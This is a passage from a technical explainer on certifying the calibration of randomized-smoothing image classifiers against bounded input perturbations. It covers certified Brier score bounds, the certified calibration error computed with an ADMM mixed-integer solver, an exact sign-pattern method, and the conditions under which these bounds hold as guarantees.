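The formula treats each $c_i$ as a constant. If the attacker could change the first label in the example to a wrong one while keeping the confidence at 0.70, the squared gap would be 0.49 instead of 0.16. The Brier score could then reach (0.49 + 0.4225)/2 = 0.456, so 0.291 would no longer be an upper limit.

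Wrong predictions need a label certificate too, because an attacker can raise the Brier score by correcting an error if the confidence is low. Certified accuracy doesn't require this certificate, since correcting an error only raises the accuracy. Suppose a classifier with many labels makes a wrong prediction with a confidence between 0.20 and 0.30. The formula gives a squared gap of at most 0.09. If the attacker could switch the prediction to the correct label at a confidence of 0.20, the squared gap would be 0.64. With two labels, correcting an error cannot raise the score, because the confidence never falls below 0.5.

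### How loose the bound can be

Emde and colleagues call the bound tight because the worst-case confidences lie inside the intervals and no smaller bound is guaranteed to hold given only those intervals. An attacker may still not be able to produce these confidences. To reach the certified Brier score under the mean-based limits, a single network would have to behave like the extreme half-space classifier around every image in the dataset. The true worst case for an ordinary network is probably lower.

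The width of the intervals matters a great deal. Consider a classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, so that it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. With 100,000 noisy copies, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.25$, the mean-based interval is 0.60 to 0.99, and the certified Brier score is

$$0.9 \times 0.40^2 + 0.1 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.24$$

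Most of the rise in the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.24 comes from the correct predictions, whose squared gaps grow from 0.01 to 0.16. The wrong predictions add less because their squared gaps were already 0.81 and cannot exceed 1. If the scores of all the noisy copies lie between 0.88 and 0.92, the distribution-based interval is 0.82 to 0.925 and the certified Brier score is only 0.11.

### Calibration and separation

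The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. To see this, suppose the predictions fall into groups with identical confidences. Group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the predictions, its confidence is $p_k$, and a fraction $q_k$ of it is correct. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split step by step. The mean squared gap inside the group is

$$q_k (1 - p_k)^2 + (1 - q_k) \, p_k^2 = p_k^2 - 2 p_k q_k + q_k = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k (1 - q_k)$$

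and summing over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k \, q_k (1 - q_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero when every group's confidence matches its accuracy. The refinement term is zero when every group is entirely right or entirely wrong, so it penalises a classifier that is calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) notes. According to *Classifier Calibration*, Sanders found this split for the Brier score in 1963, and DeGroot and Fienberg extended it in 1983 to proper scoring rules, which are scores that a forecaster cannot improve by misreporting a probability.

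In the workshop version, Emde and colleagues write that changes in the Brier score of a certified classifier reflect only changes in calibration, because its accuracy is constant. This is too strong. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives a finer version of the formula for top-label confidence, in which the refinement term is

$$a(1 - a) - \sum_k w_k (q_k - a)^2$$

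where $a$ is the overall accuracy. A label certificate fixes $a$, and with it the first part. The second part, called resolution, depends on which predictions share a confidence, and an attacker can change that without touching a label.

Take 20 predictions. Ten have confidence 0.9, and nine of those are right. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and six of those are right. Here are two attacks that keep all the labels:

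| Confidences | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.165 |
| All 20 predictions moved to 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Right predictions moved to 0.95, wrong ones to 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.078 |

The first attack raises the Brier score only by reducing resolution. The classifier stays perfectly calibrated, since 15 of the 20 predictions are right. The second attack makes the classifier badly calibrated but more than halves the Brier score, because the confidences now perfectly separate right predictions from wrong ones. A higher Brier score therefore does not necessarily mean worse calibration, and a limit on the ECE needs its own calculation. The conference paper drops the workshop version's claim and describes the Brier score as a unified measure of calibration and discriminative performance.

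### Results on smoothed classifiers

Emde and colleagues computed the certified Brier score for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and $\alpha = 0.001$. They computed the intervals with the mean-based bound and tried radii from 0 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 3.0 on ImageNet.

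The certified Brier score rose with the radius on both datasets. For networks with little smoothing, it roughly doubled by $R = 0.25$. With more smoothing, it started higher but rose by less than half over the same range. The least smoothed networks therefore scored best at small radii and the most smoothed at large radii.

The score rises more slowly at higher noise levels because the confidence intervals are narrower. For the classifier with confidence 0.90 and 90% accuracy, the certified Brier score at $R = 0.25$ is 0.24 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.11 with $\sigma = 1$. The score probably starts higher at higher noise levels because more noise lowers accuracy.

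Emde and colleagues only plotted these results, but they list values for a second set of ImageNet networks, which Salman and colleagues trained on attacked as well as noisy images. The values come from the narrower distribution-based intervals. Each cell gives the certified Brier score, with the certified accuracy in brackets.

| σ | R = 0.05 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
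| 0.25 | 0.167 (66%) | 0.322 (58%) | none certified | none certified | none certified |
| 0.50 | 0.178 (58%) | 0.234 (53%) | 0.352 (46%) | none certified | none certified |
| 1.00 | 0.197 (43%) | 0.228 (39%) | 0.271 (36%) | 0.403 (29%) | 0.663 (22%) |

One caveat is that the distribution-based upper limit can be too low for the confidence when another label overtakes.

A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the certified score is already above this at $R = 0.5$, so the certificate does not rule out an attacker making the confidences worse than a constant 0.5. At $\sigma = 1$ the score stays below 0.25 at $R = 0.5$, but the network's label is certified correct for only 39% of the images, compared with 58% at $\sigma = 0.25$.

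The score also excludes images without a label certificate. An upper bound for the whole dataset would have to give each of them the largest possible squared gap, which is 1. If 70% of the images had a certificate and their certified Brier score was 0.30, the bound for the whole dataset would be 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

The set of images shrinks as the radius grows, so the curve for a network compares different images at different radii. Emde and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 calculation for each network using only the images with a label certificate at every radius shown. On these images, the certified Brier score was much lower and barely rose at small and medium radii. The fixed and changing sets are identical at the largest radius, so most of the rise on the fixed set must come near that radius. The early rise in the main results comes largely from images with a small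 certified radius. The network's predictions on noisy copies of these images disagree, and their averaged scores can change quickly.

Sampling error requires a small correction to the certified Brier score. Each image has a chance of up to 0.001 of a wrong label certificate and up to 0.001 of a wrong interval. Among 500 images, the expected number with either error is at most one, and the chance of more than five is below 0.1%. Either error changes an image's squared gap by at most 1, so adding 5 divided by the number of certified images covers up to five errors. With 250 certified images, this adds 0.02. The choice of images can cause a larger error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of 0.001, the average over 500 random images can be about 0.08 below the average for all images of the same kind. The certified Brier score is a guarantee for the images tested, and a claim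 about new images needs this wider margin.

Across all their networks, including those they later fine-tuned, Emde and colleagues found that higher certified accuracy went with a lower certified Brier score at small radii but a higher one at large radii. They suggest, but did not test, that a wide lead over the runner-up label helps certified accuracy at large radii but can also make a network overconfident. Omitting images from the score may also contribute, because a network that certifies more labels at a large radius must include more images that only just qualify, and those images have wide intervals.

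## The worst-case expected calibration error

The Brier score adds up one squared gap per prediction, so the worst confidence for each prediction does not depend on the others. But the ECE compares the mean confidence of each bin with the bin's accuracy, so the worst confidence for one prediction depends on which other predictions share its bin.

Emde and colleagues introduced the certified calibration error (CCE) in the workshop version of their paper and kept the definition in the conference version. It is the largest ECE that an attacker can cause on a dataset by moving each input by at most $R$:

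$$\text{CCE} = \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le R \text{ for all } i} \; \text{ECE}\bigl(x_1 + \delta_1, \dots, x_n + \delta_n\bigr)$$

As with the certified Brier score, the dataset contains only inputs whose label certificate reaches $R$, so the attacker cannot change whether a prediction is correct. The bins have equal width. This maximum has no simple formula, so Emde and colleagues search for it with a numerical solver and call the result the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE).

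### Cancelling gaps and crossing edges

The formula for the ECE weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions. Multiplying this out removes the averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl| \sum_{i \in B_m} (c_i - z_i) \Bigr|$$

A right prediction ($c_i = 1$) adds $1 - z_i$ to its bin's sum, and a wrong one ($c_i = 0$) subtracts $z_i$. If both kinds are in the same bin, their gaps partly cancel.

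The Brier example has two predictions. The right one can have any confidence from 0.60 to 0.70, and the wrong one any confidence from 0.60 to 0.65. The Brier score is highest when the right prediction has confidence 0.60 and the wrong one 0.65. With three equal bins, whose edges are at 1/3 and 2/3, both confidences lie in the middle bin, so the sum is 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25 and the ECE is only 0.125.

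Now keep the wrong prediction at 0.65 and raise the confidence of the right one:

| Confidence of the right prediction | Its bin | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | middle | 0.125 | 0.291 |
| 0.65 | middle | 0.150 | 0.273 |
| just below 2/3 | middle | 0.158 | 0.267 |
| 2/3 | top | 0.492 | 0.267 |
| 0.70 | top | 0.475 | 0.256 |

The ECE rises slowly at first. The middle bin is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.625 and an accuracy of 0.5, so raising either confidence widens the bin's gap. When the correct prediction's confidence reaches 2/3, it enters the top bin, where no other prediction offsets its gap of 0.33, and the ECE triples. The Brier score falls throughout, so the confidences that maximize the ECE do not maximize the Brier score.

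The ECE is at most the mean absolute gap, and equals it when no gaps cancel within a bin. In this example the largest mean absolute gap is (0.40 + 0.65)/2 = 0.525. With three bins the attacker cannot reach it, because a right prediction at 0.60 must share the middle bin with the wrong one. With twenty bins of width 0.05, confidences of 0.60 and 0.65 fall into different bins and the worst ECE is 0.525. With ten bins it is 0.475, and with five bins, where both predictions always share a bin, it is 0.175. A certified calibration error can therefore be interpreted only if the bins are known.

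Even without binning, ECE can jump after an arbitrarily small change in predictions. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two inputs whose true outcomes are 0 and 1. A predictor that gives both inputs a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. Changing the predictions to $1/2 - \epsilon$ and $1/2 + \epsilon$, respectively, raises the ECE to $1/2 - \epsilon$, however small $\epsilon$ is. With equal-width bins, the changed predictor's measured error is 0 for an odd number of bins and about 1/2 for an even number, because only an even number puts an edge at 1/2. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) plotted the same effect on 1,000 samples, with every number of bins from 1 to 100. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binned estimates are also biased.

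One prediction that crosses a bin edge changes the ECE by at most about $2/n$, or 0.001 for 2,000 predictions, because its gap leaves one bin's sum and enters another's. But an attacker who perturbs every input can push many predictions across edges at once. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid this problem by shrinking each bin, so that the predictions they count stay away from its edges.

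### The mixed-integer program

Emde and colleagues search over confidences instead of perturbations, letting each confidence vary independently within its certified interval. Their proof that this gives the same maximum as a search over perturbations assumes that the intervals are tight, meaning that the attacker can reach every combination of confidences within them. As with the certified Brier score, a real attacker probably cannot, in which case the maximum over the intervals is larger than the CCE.

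The search has two parts, because the attacker has to pick a bin for every prediction as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues give each part its own variables:

- The assignment $a_{i,m}$ is 1 if prediction $i$ belongs to bin $m$ and 0 otherwise.
- The confidence $z_{i,m}$ is the value that prediction $i$ would have if it were in bin $m$.

The objective is the formula for the ECE with the assignments written out:

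$$\text{maximise} \quad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl| \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,m} \, (c_i - z_{i,m}) \Bigr|$$

A problem like this, with some variables restricted to whole numbers and others free to vary continuously, is a mixed-integer program. Three constraints keep the solution consistent:

1. Every prediction belongs to exactly one bin, so $\sum_m a_{i,m} = 1$.
2. The confidence $z_{i,m}$ lies inside both the certified interval of prediction $i$ and the edges of bin $m$.
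3. If the interval and the bin do not overlap, the prediction cannot reach the bin, and $a_{i,m} = 0$.

For the two predictions, the second constraint gives these ranges:

| Prediction | Bottom bin | Middle bin | Top bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.60 to 0.70 | unreachable | 0.60 to 0.667 | 0.667 to 0.70 |
| Wrong, 0.60 to 0.65 | unreachable | 0.60 to 0.65 | unreachable |

Only two assignments are possible. If both predictions are in the middle bin, the ECE is at most 0.158. If the correct one moves to the top bin, the ECE is at most 0.492, which is the worst case.

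The table also shows why each prediction needs a separate confidence for each bin. In the middle bin, the worst confidence for the correct prediction is the highest allowed, because the bin is overconfident. In the top bin, where that prediction is the only one, its worst confidence is the lowest allowed.

Once every prediction is assigned to a bin, the worst confidences are easy to find. The absolute value of a bin's sum is largest either when all its confidences are at their lower limits or when all are at their upper limits, so one can compute both and keep the larger. Finding the worst assignment is hard because there can be too many to check. If each of 2,000 predictions can reach three bins, there are $3^{2000}$ possible assignments, a number with 955 digits.

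### How the solver works

The solver is a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a difficult problem into easier pieces, gives each piece its own copy of the variables, and updates the copies in turn while gradually forcing them to match.

The first difficulty is that a gradient cannot move a variable that has to be 0 or 1. Emde and colleagues get round this with a trick from Wu and Ghanem (2016), in *ℓp-Box ADMM*. For a list $a$ of $d$ numbers,

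$$a \in \{0,1\}^d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad a \in [0,1]^d \;\text{ and }\; \Bigl\| a - \tfrac{1}{2} \Bigr\|_2^2 = \frac{d}{4}$$

The first condition on the right describes a box and the second a sphere. Inside the box, every number is within 1/2 of 1/2, so the squared distances add up to at most $d/4$, with equality only if every number is 0 or 1. When $d = 2$, the box is a square and the sphere is the circle through its four corners, so they meet only at the corners.

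The box and sphere constraints together have the same solutions as the original binary constraint, although Emde and colleagues describe the change in the workshop version as a relaxation. The solver can now pass through fractional assignments, such as 0.7 of a prediction in one bin and 0.3 in another, before reaching a binary one.

The solver keeps three extra copies of its variables: one copy of the assignments that must lie in the box, one that must lie on the sphere, and one copy of the confidences that must respect their limits. It then minimises the negative of the ECE plus a penalty for each violated constraint. If $r$ is the amount of a violation, its penalty is

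$$\lambda^\top r + \frac{\rho}{2} \|r\|_2^2$$

The weight $\rho$ sets how heavily a violation is penalized, and the multiplier $\lambda$ grows for as long as the same violation persists. Three of the five penalties tie the copies to the originals. The other two require each prediction to have one bin and that bin to be reachable.

Each round of the solver has four steps:

1. Move the assignments, and then the confidences, one gradient step in the direction that raises the ECE and reduces the penalties.
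2. Reset the copy of the confidences to the current values, and clip any that are outside their limits.
3. Reset the two copies of the assignments. Clip the box copy to between 0 and 1, and move the sphere copy in a straight line from the centre until it lies on the sphere.
4. Add $\rho$ times the remaining violation to each multiplier.

In the second and third steps, the solver adds $\lambda/\rho$ to the current values before it clips or moves them.

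Suppose the assignments are currently 0.7 and 0.4 and all the multipliers are zero. The box copy is also (0.7, 0.4). The sphere copy is (1.13, 0.18), because the point has to move outwards until it is 0.71 from the centre (0.5, 0.5). In the next round, the penalty for differing from the sphere copy raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.4, and after many rounds the assignments approach 1 and 0.

The weight $\rho$ has to grow slowly. If it is large too early, the penalties outweigh the ECE and the solver can diverge. In one setting that worked across datasets, $\rho$ started at 0.01 and grew by 0.4% per round. At that rate it takes about 1,700 rounds to reach 10, the value at which Emde and colleagues stop increasing it.

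The starting assignments affected the results more than any other setting. Starting each prediction with an equal share of $1/M$ in every bin worked much better than starting it in the bin that contains its unattacked confidence. Emde and colleagues plotted the assignments of ten predictions across 15 bins. The assignments began equal, favoured some bins after 500 rounds, and were almost exactly 0 or 1 after 3,000.

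The starting confidences mattered less. Emde and colleagues recommend running the solver twice, once from the unattacked confidences and once from the confidences that maximise the Brier score, and keeping the larger result.

They also recommend computing the ECE after every round, because the largest value usually appears well before the solver settles, when the assignments are still fractional. Each time, they copy the assignments and confidences, project the copy onto the nearest values that satisfy all the constraints, and compute its ECE. The ACCE is the largest value found, so it is always the ECE of some permitted set of confidences.

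### What it costs, and what it does not promise

On CIFAR-10, the solver always converged in under 3,000 iterations. With 7,000 certified predictions and 15 bins, it solves for 105,000 assignments and the same number of confidences. This took less than two minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The computation per iteration is proportional to the number of predictions times the number of bins.

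The total computing time is higher because a careful estimate takes more than one run. When Emde and colleagues compared trained networks, they ran the solver 16 times for each ACCE, using every combination of two starting points, two step sizes for the confidences, two for the assignments and two growth rates for $\rho$, and kept the largest value. For the networks they started from, these runs took about 320 GPU hours, compared with about 1,000 for randomized smoothing of the same networks.

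The method can settle on a solution that is not the maximum. Wu and Ghanem prove that it converges when the objective is quadratic and the other constraints are linear, but only to a local solution, and they say that a global one is not guaranteed. Even this proof does not directly cover the ECE objective, which contains absolute values of products of assignments and confidences. For the calibration problem, the evidence of convergence comes from the runs, in which all the constraints ended up satisfied.

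### Comparison with two simpler methods

Emde and colleagues compared ADMM with two other ways of finding a high ECE. The simpler one takes the confidences that maximise the Brier score and computes their ECE. In the two-prediction example, this gives 0.125 instead of 0.492.

The other method is gradient ascent on a differentiable version of the ECE, the dECE, which Bohdal and colleagues proposed. The dECE replaces the hard assignment to one bin with a soft one that spreads each prediction over several bins. If $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_{M-1}$ are the edges between the bins, prediction $i$ belongs to bin $m$ to a degree proportional to

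$$\exp\!\left( \frac{m \, z_i - (\beta_1 + \dots + \beta_{m-1})}{\tau} \right)$$

The exponent for bin $m+1$ exceeds the one for bin $m$ exactly when $z_i$ is above the edge $\beta_m$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the edge is. With three bins and $\tau = 0.01$, a confidence of 0.65 belongs 84% to the middle bin and 16% to the top one. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the dECE converges to the ordinary ECE. Emde and colleagues started at 0.01 and reduced $\tau$ to about one millionth, where the dECE and ECE usually differed by less than one millionth.

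Gradient ascent can easily get stuck, because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose three predictions share the middle bin. Two are right, with confidences fixed at 0.5, and the third is wrong, with an unattacked confidence of 0.60 that the attacker can move between 0.55 and 0.70. The ECE is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.60)/3 = 0.13. Lowering the third confidence makes its overconfidence cancel less of the underconfidence of the other two, so gradient ascent lowers it to 0.55, where the ECE is 0.15. Raising it to 0.70 would move the wrong prediction into the top bin and give an ECE of (1.0 + 0.70)/3 = 0.57. Even with the soft edges at $\tau = 0.01$, a confidence of 0.60 belongs only 0.1% to the top bin, which is too little to reverse the gradient. Starting from the Brier-worst confidences would solve this case immediately, since they put the wrong prediction at 0.70.

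ADMM is less prone to this problem because the choice of bin is a separate variable. The solver can shift weight towards the top bin before the confidence moves there.

In the experiments with the dECE, the starting confidences usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the results, and step sizes and other settings barely mattered. Emde and colleagues tried starting from unattacked confidences, Brier-worst confidences and two kinds of random confidences, and none was always best. For ADMM, the starting confidences made little difference.

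The main comparison used Cohen and colleagues' networks with mean-based intervals, on 2,000 certified CIFAR-10 images and on the certified images among 500 from ImageNet. ADMM found the highest error throughout, up to about 0.2 above the error found with the dECE, which is a large difference for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

Emde and colleagues tuned both methods carefully, running 2,000 trials of the dECE for each combination of dataset, noise level and radius, and between 259 and 1,560 trials of ADMM. The best ADMM result beat the best dECE result by a clear margin. Even with one fixed group of settings, ADMM was at least as good as the best of the 2,000 dECE trials in 17 of 19 combinations.

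### Why the methods agree at large radii

At large radii, all three methods returned almost the same error. Emde and colleagues suggest that the confidences that maximise the ECE and those that maximise the Brier score become the same. They note that this is obvious when the predictions are all right or all wrong and the confidences have no limits, and conjecture that it also holds when some predictions are right and others wrong.

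With at least two bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) reaches its maximum of 1 when every correct prediction has confidence 0 and every wrong one has confidence 1. These confidences also give the worst Brier score. They put the correct and wrong predictions in different bins, so their errors don't cancel.

Real intervals have limits, but the same argument works if they are wide enough. The earlier classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time. With five bins of width 0.2 and the narrow interval of 0.82 to 0.925, every prediction stays in the top bin. The Brier-worst confidences give an ECE of 0.07, while lowering every confidence to 0.82 gives 0.08. With the wide interval of 0.60 to 0.99, the Brier-worst confidences put the right predictions at 0.60 and the wrong ones at 0.99, in different bins. The ECE is then 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.46. This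 is the worst case, because the errors on right and wrong predictions no longer cancel within a bin. Any method that starts from the Brier-worst confidences therefore starts at the worst-case ECE for this interval.

The values for Salman and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which come from distribution-based intervals, show the same trend. Each cell gives the ACCE, followed in brackets by the square root of the certified Brier score. The ECE can't be larger than this square root, because the mean absolute gap never exceeds the square root of the mean squared gap.

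| σ | R = 0.05 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 (0.41) | 0.50 (0.57) | none certified | none certified | none certified |
| 0.50 | 0.15 (0.42) | 0.36 (0.48) | 0.54 (0.59) | none certified | none certified |
| 1.00 | 0.13 (0.44) | 0.33 (0.48) | 0.38 (0.52) | 0.57 (0.63) | 0.81 (0.81) |

At $R = 0.05$ the ACCE is less than half the limit in brackets. At $\sigma = 1$ and $R = 3.0$ the ACCE is 0.809 and the limit is 0.814, so there is hardly any cancelling left and the solver's result can be at most about 0.005 too low.

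The errors are large in absolute terms. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.5 might make the confidences differ from the accuracy by 50 percentage points on average without changing any label.

The ACCE can also grow much faster than the certified Brier score at small radii. For one of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at $\sigma = 0.12$, increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.20 raised the ACCE from 0.11 to 0.28 but the certified Brier score only from 0.09 to 0.11. This is probably because slightly wider intervals allow many right and wrong predictions to move into different bins, which removes much of the cancelling between their errors but hardly changes any single squared gap.

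### An exact answer for a small number of bins

The comparison with weaker methods does not show how close ADMM comes to the maximum. For the number of bins Emde and colleagues used, one can compute the maximum exactly.

The absolute value of a bin's sum is either the sum or its negative. Counting the sum treats the bin as underconfident, and counting its negative treats it as overconfident. If we fix this choice for every bin in advance, the objective becomes an ordinary sum over predictions, and we can optimize each prediction separately. For each bin that a prediction can reach, we use its lowest allowed confidence there if the bin counts as underconfident and its highest if the bin counts as overconfident. We then put the prediction in the bin where it adds the most to the total.

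Repeating this for every possible pattern of decisions and keeping the largest total gives the true maximum over the intervals, because a pattern with the wrong sign for some bin can only understate the ECE. In the two-prediction example, the best pattern treats the middle bin as overconfident and the top bin as underconfident. The incorrect prediction adds 0.65 and the correct one adds 0.33, which gives 0.492 again.

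With 15 bins there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ patterns. For 7,000 predictions, each pattern takes about 105,000 simple steps, so all of them take about 3.4 billion, which a modern computer can do in seconds. Each added bin doubles the number of patterns and adds steps to each one, so 30 bins would take about 65,000 times as long. The method also needs fixed bin edges, so it does not work for equal-count bins, whose edges move with the confidences.

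## Whether the approximate bound is a guarantee

Emde and colleagues describe their work as "a certificate (upper bound) on the calibration error", but they call the ACCE itself an "empirical, approximate certificate". The ECE under attack can exceed the ACCE for several reasons, most of which can be fixed. Any fix below without a named source is a short derivation from the definitions and has not been tested in published work.

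### The solver can stop too early

The ADMM solver is not guaranteed to find the highest ECE that the intervals permit, so the ACCE can be lower than that maximum but never higher. If it is lower, it is not a valid upper bound. Keeping the largest of 16 runs makes a shortfall less likely, but no number of runs can rule one out.

The two upper limits from the previous section, the mean gap and the square root of the certified Brier score, need no solver. Let $g_i$ be the worst gap of prediction $i$, which is $1 - l_i$ if the prediction is right and $u_i$ if it is wrong. Then, for any permitted confidences,

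$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2} \;=\; \sqrt{\text{CBS}}$$

In the example with two predictions and three bins, the two limits are 0.525 and 0.540, and the true maximum is 0.492.

The second limit can be computed from published numbers alone. For one of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at $\sigma = 0.12$, the solver found 0.11 at a radius of 0.05, where the limit from the certified Brier score is 0.295. At a radius of 0.20, the solver found 0.28 and the limit is 0.33, so a maximum the solver missed could be only about 0.05 higher.

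Both limits ignore that overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, even where the attacker cannot prevent it. A classifier that always has confidence 0.90 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its mean absolute gap between confidence and correctness is 0.18 before any attack. The limits can therefore rule out very bad calibration but cannot show that calibration stays good.

The exact method from the previous section closes the gap for a small number of fixed bins. Give each bin a sign $s_m$, which is $+1$ if the bin counts as underconfident and $-1$ if it counts as overconfident. Let $z_{i,m}(s_m)$ be the lowest confidence that prediction $i$ can have in bin $m$ if the sign is $+1$, and the highest if it is $-1$. The maximum over the intervals is

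$$\max \text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{s \in \{-1, 1\}^M} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{m \text{ reachable}} \; s_m \bigl( c_i - z_{i,m}(s_m) \bigr)$$

If the classifier has only two labels, its confidence never falls below 0.5. Its confidence can then fall in only eight of the 15 bins, so 256 sign patterns are enough instead of 32,768.

### Intervals wider than the truth

A real attacker probably cannot reach every confidence in the certified intervals. The maximum over the intervals is then at least as large as the true worst case, the CCE, so this error does not make the bound too low.

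Combined with a solver that errs low, however, this means the ACCE can be above or below the CCE. Take the two predictions again, and suppose the solver misses the bin crossing and returns 0.158. If the attacker can actually move the right prediction only between 0.62 and 0.65, the CCE is 0.15 and the ACCE happens to be a valid bound. If the attacker can move it up to 0.68, the CCE is 0.492 and the ACCE is less than a third of it.

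The slack comes entirely from the ends of the intervals. The averaged score changes continuously as the input moves, so an attacker who can reach two confidences can also reach every value between them. Every combination of reachable confidences is also possible, because the attacker perturbs each input separately. The CCE therefore equals the maximum over the intervals that the attacker can reach.

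This suggests measuring the slack by attacking each image twice, once to raise its confidence and once to lower it, and running the exact method on the intervals between the two resulting confidences. Apart from sampling error, this gives an ECE that an attacker can cause, which is a lower limit on the CCE. Running the exact method on the certified intervals gives an upper limit.

### Two thousand chances to fail

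An upper bound on the ECE is guaranteed only if every interval and every label certificate holds. For 2,000 images at $\alpha = 0.001$, up to two intervals and up to two label certificates will be wrong on average.

As with the certified Brier score, one can add a margin for the failures afterwards. Each affected image changes the ECE by at most 0.001, so adding 0.011 to the exact maximum covers up to 11 failures. The probability that more than 11 images are affected is below 0.001.

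The other repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of images. With 100,000 noisy copies, this widens the Hoeffding margin only from about 0.006 to 0.009, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. For a sample mean of 0.90 at $\sigma = R = 0.25$, the lower end of the mean-based interval drops by about half a percentage point, and the distribution-based interval widens from 0.82–0.93 to 0.81–0.93. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses the same division when it certifies many images at once to set one threshold.

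The divisor should be the number of images the procedure tried to certify, because an unlucky draw of noise can both produce a wrong label certificate and put the image into the certified set. For 10,000 images with two certificates each, the margin is 0.0094.

Even if every interval is correct, another gap remains, because the intervals cover the exact averaged score but users see an average over sampled copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found this gap in a method that returns sets of labels. Its guarantee held for the exact average, but the implementation used a sampled one. They call the guarantee invalid in practice, although the method worked well in experiments. They repair it by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average before the attack and again to the average after it.

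The same repair works for calibration. If the deployed classifier averages over 1,000 copies of each input, each interval must widen by 0.087 on both sides to cover the sampling error in all 2,000 averages with probability 99.9%. The interval of 0.60 to 0.99 then becomes 0.51 to 1. With 100,000 copies, each side widens by only 0.009.

Dividing $\alpha$ gives a guarantee only if the intervals come from a proof. Fillioux and colleagues instead build theirs from estimated local Lipschitz constants, and the division does not correct an estimate that is too small.

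### The vote and the average can disagree

Under Emde and colleagues' definitions, the label that wins the vote may not have the largest averaged score. The mean-based interval covers this case, but the distribution-based interval does not.

In the earlier example, the distribution-based upper limit was 0.60, but the largest averaged score could reach 0.69. If that prediction is wrong, the calculation understates the prediction's worst gap by 0.09. Emde and colleagues use distribution-based intervals for all their trained networks, so the flaw could affect their results.

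The simplest repair is to define the confidence as the averaged score of the label that wins the vote. The label certificate guarantees that this label stays the same throughout the ball, and both kinds of interval are valid for a fixed label. However, the reported confidence may be lower than another label's score.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the mismatch by taking the label from the averaged scores too, but this can make the certified radius much smaller. For the two-label classifier that scores 0.51 on 95% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest, the vote gives a radius of 0.41 at $\sigma = 0.25$. With 100,000 copies, the distribution-based bound certifies that the averaged score stays above one half only up to a distance of 0.09.

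### Scores on different sets of images

Like the certified Brier score, the ACCE leaves out images without a label certificate. Two networks are usually certified on different images, and a network's ACCE can fall because it loses the certificates for its hardest images.

A limit for the whole dataset, like the one for the Brier score, removes this advantage. If a share $s$ of the images has a label certificate and the exact maximum on them is $E$, then

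$$\text{ECE on all images} \;\le\; sE + (1 - s)$$

Emde and colleagues list certified accuracy, which counts only the images that are both certified and correctly labelled. It is therefore at most $s$, and putting it in place of $s$ gives a valid but higher limit. For three of Salman and colleagues' ImageNet networks at $R = 0.5$, with the ACCE standing in for the exact maximum, the results are:

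| σ | Certified accuracy | ACCE | Limit on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 53% | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 39% | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The network with $\sigma = 1$ has the lowest ACCE and the highest limit on all images. All three limits are too high to be useful in practice, but they show that the order of the ACCE values depends partly on which images drop out.

The exact method gives a tighter limit. A prediction without a label certificate may be right or wrong after the attack, so for each sign pattern the method chooses both the prediction's correctness and its bin. The prediction's confidence interval still applies if it comes from the mean-based bound, which needs no label certificate. An uncertified prediction with an interval of 0.20 to 0.40 therefore adds a gap of at most 0.80 instead of 1.

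Another option is to compare networks only on the images that all of them certify. The networks are then scored on the same images, but those images are easy, and adding one weak network to the comparison changes every network's score.

### One dataset and one set of bins

The ACCE is computed for one test set and one set of bins, and a maximum found with 15 bins does not limit the ECE with 20 bins.

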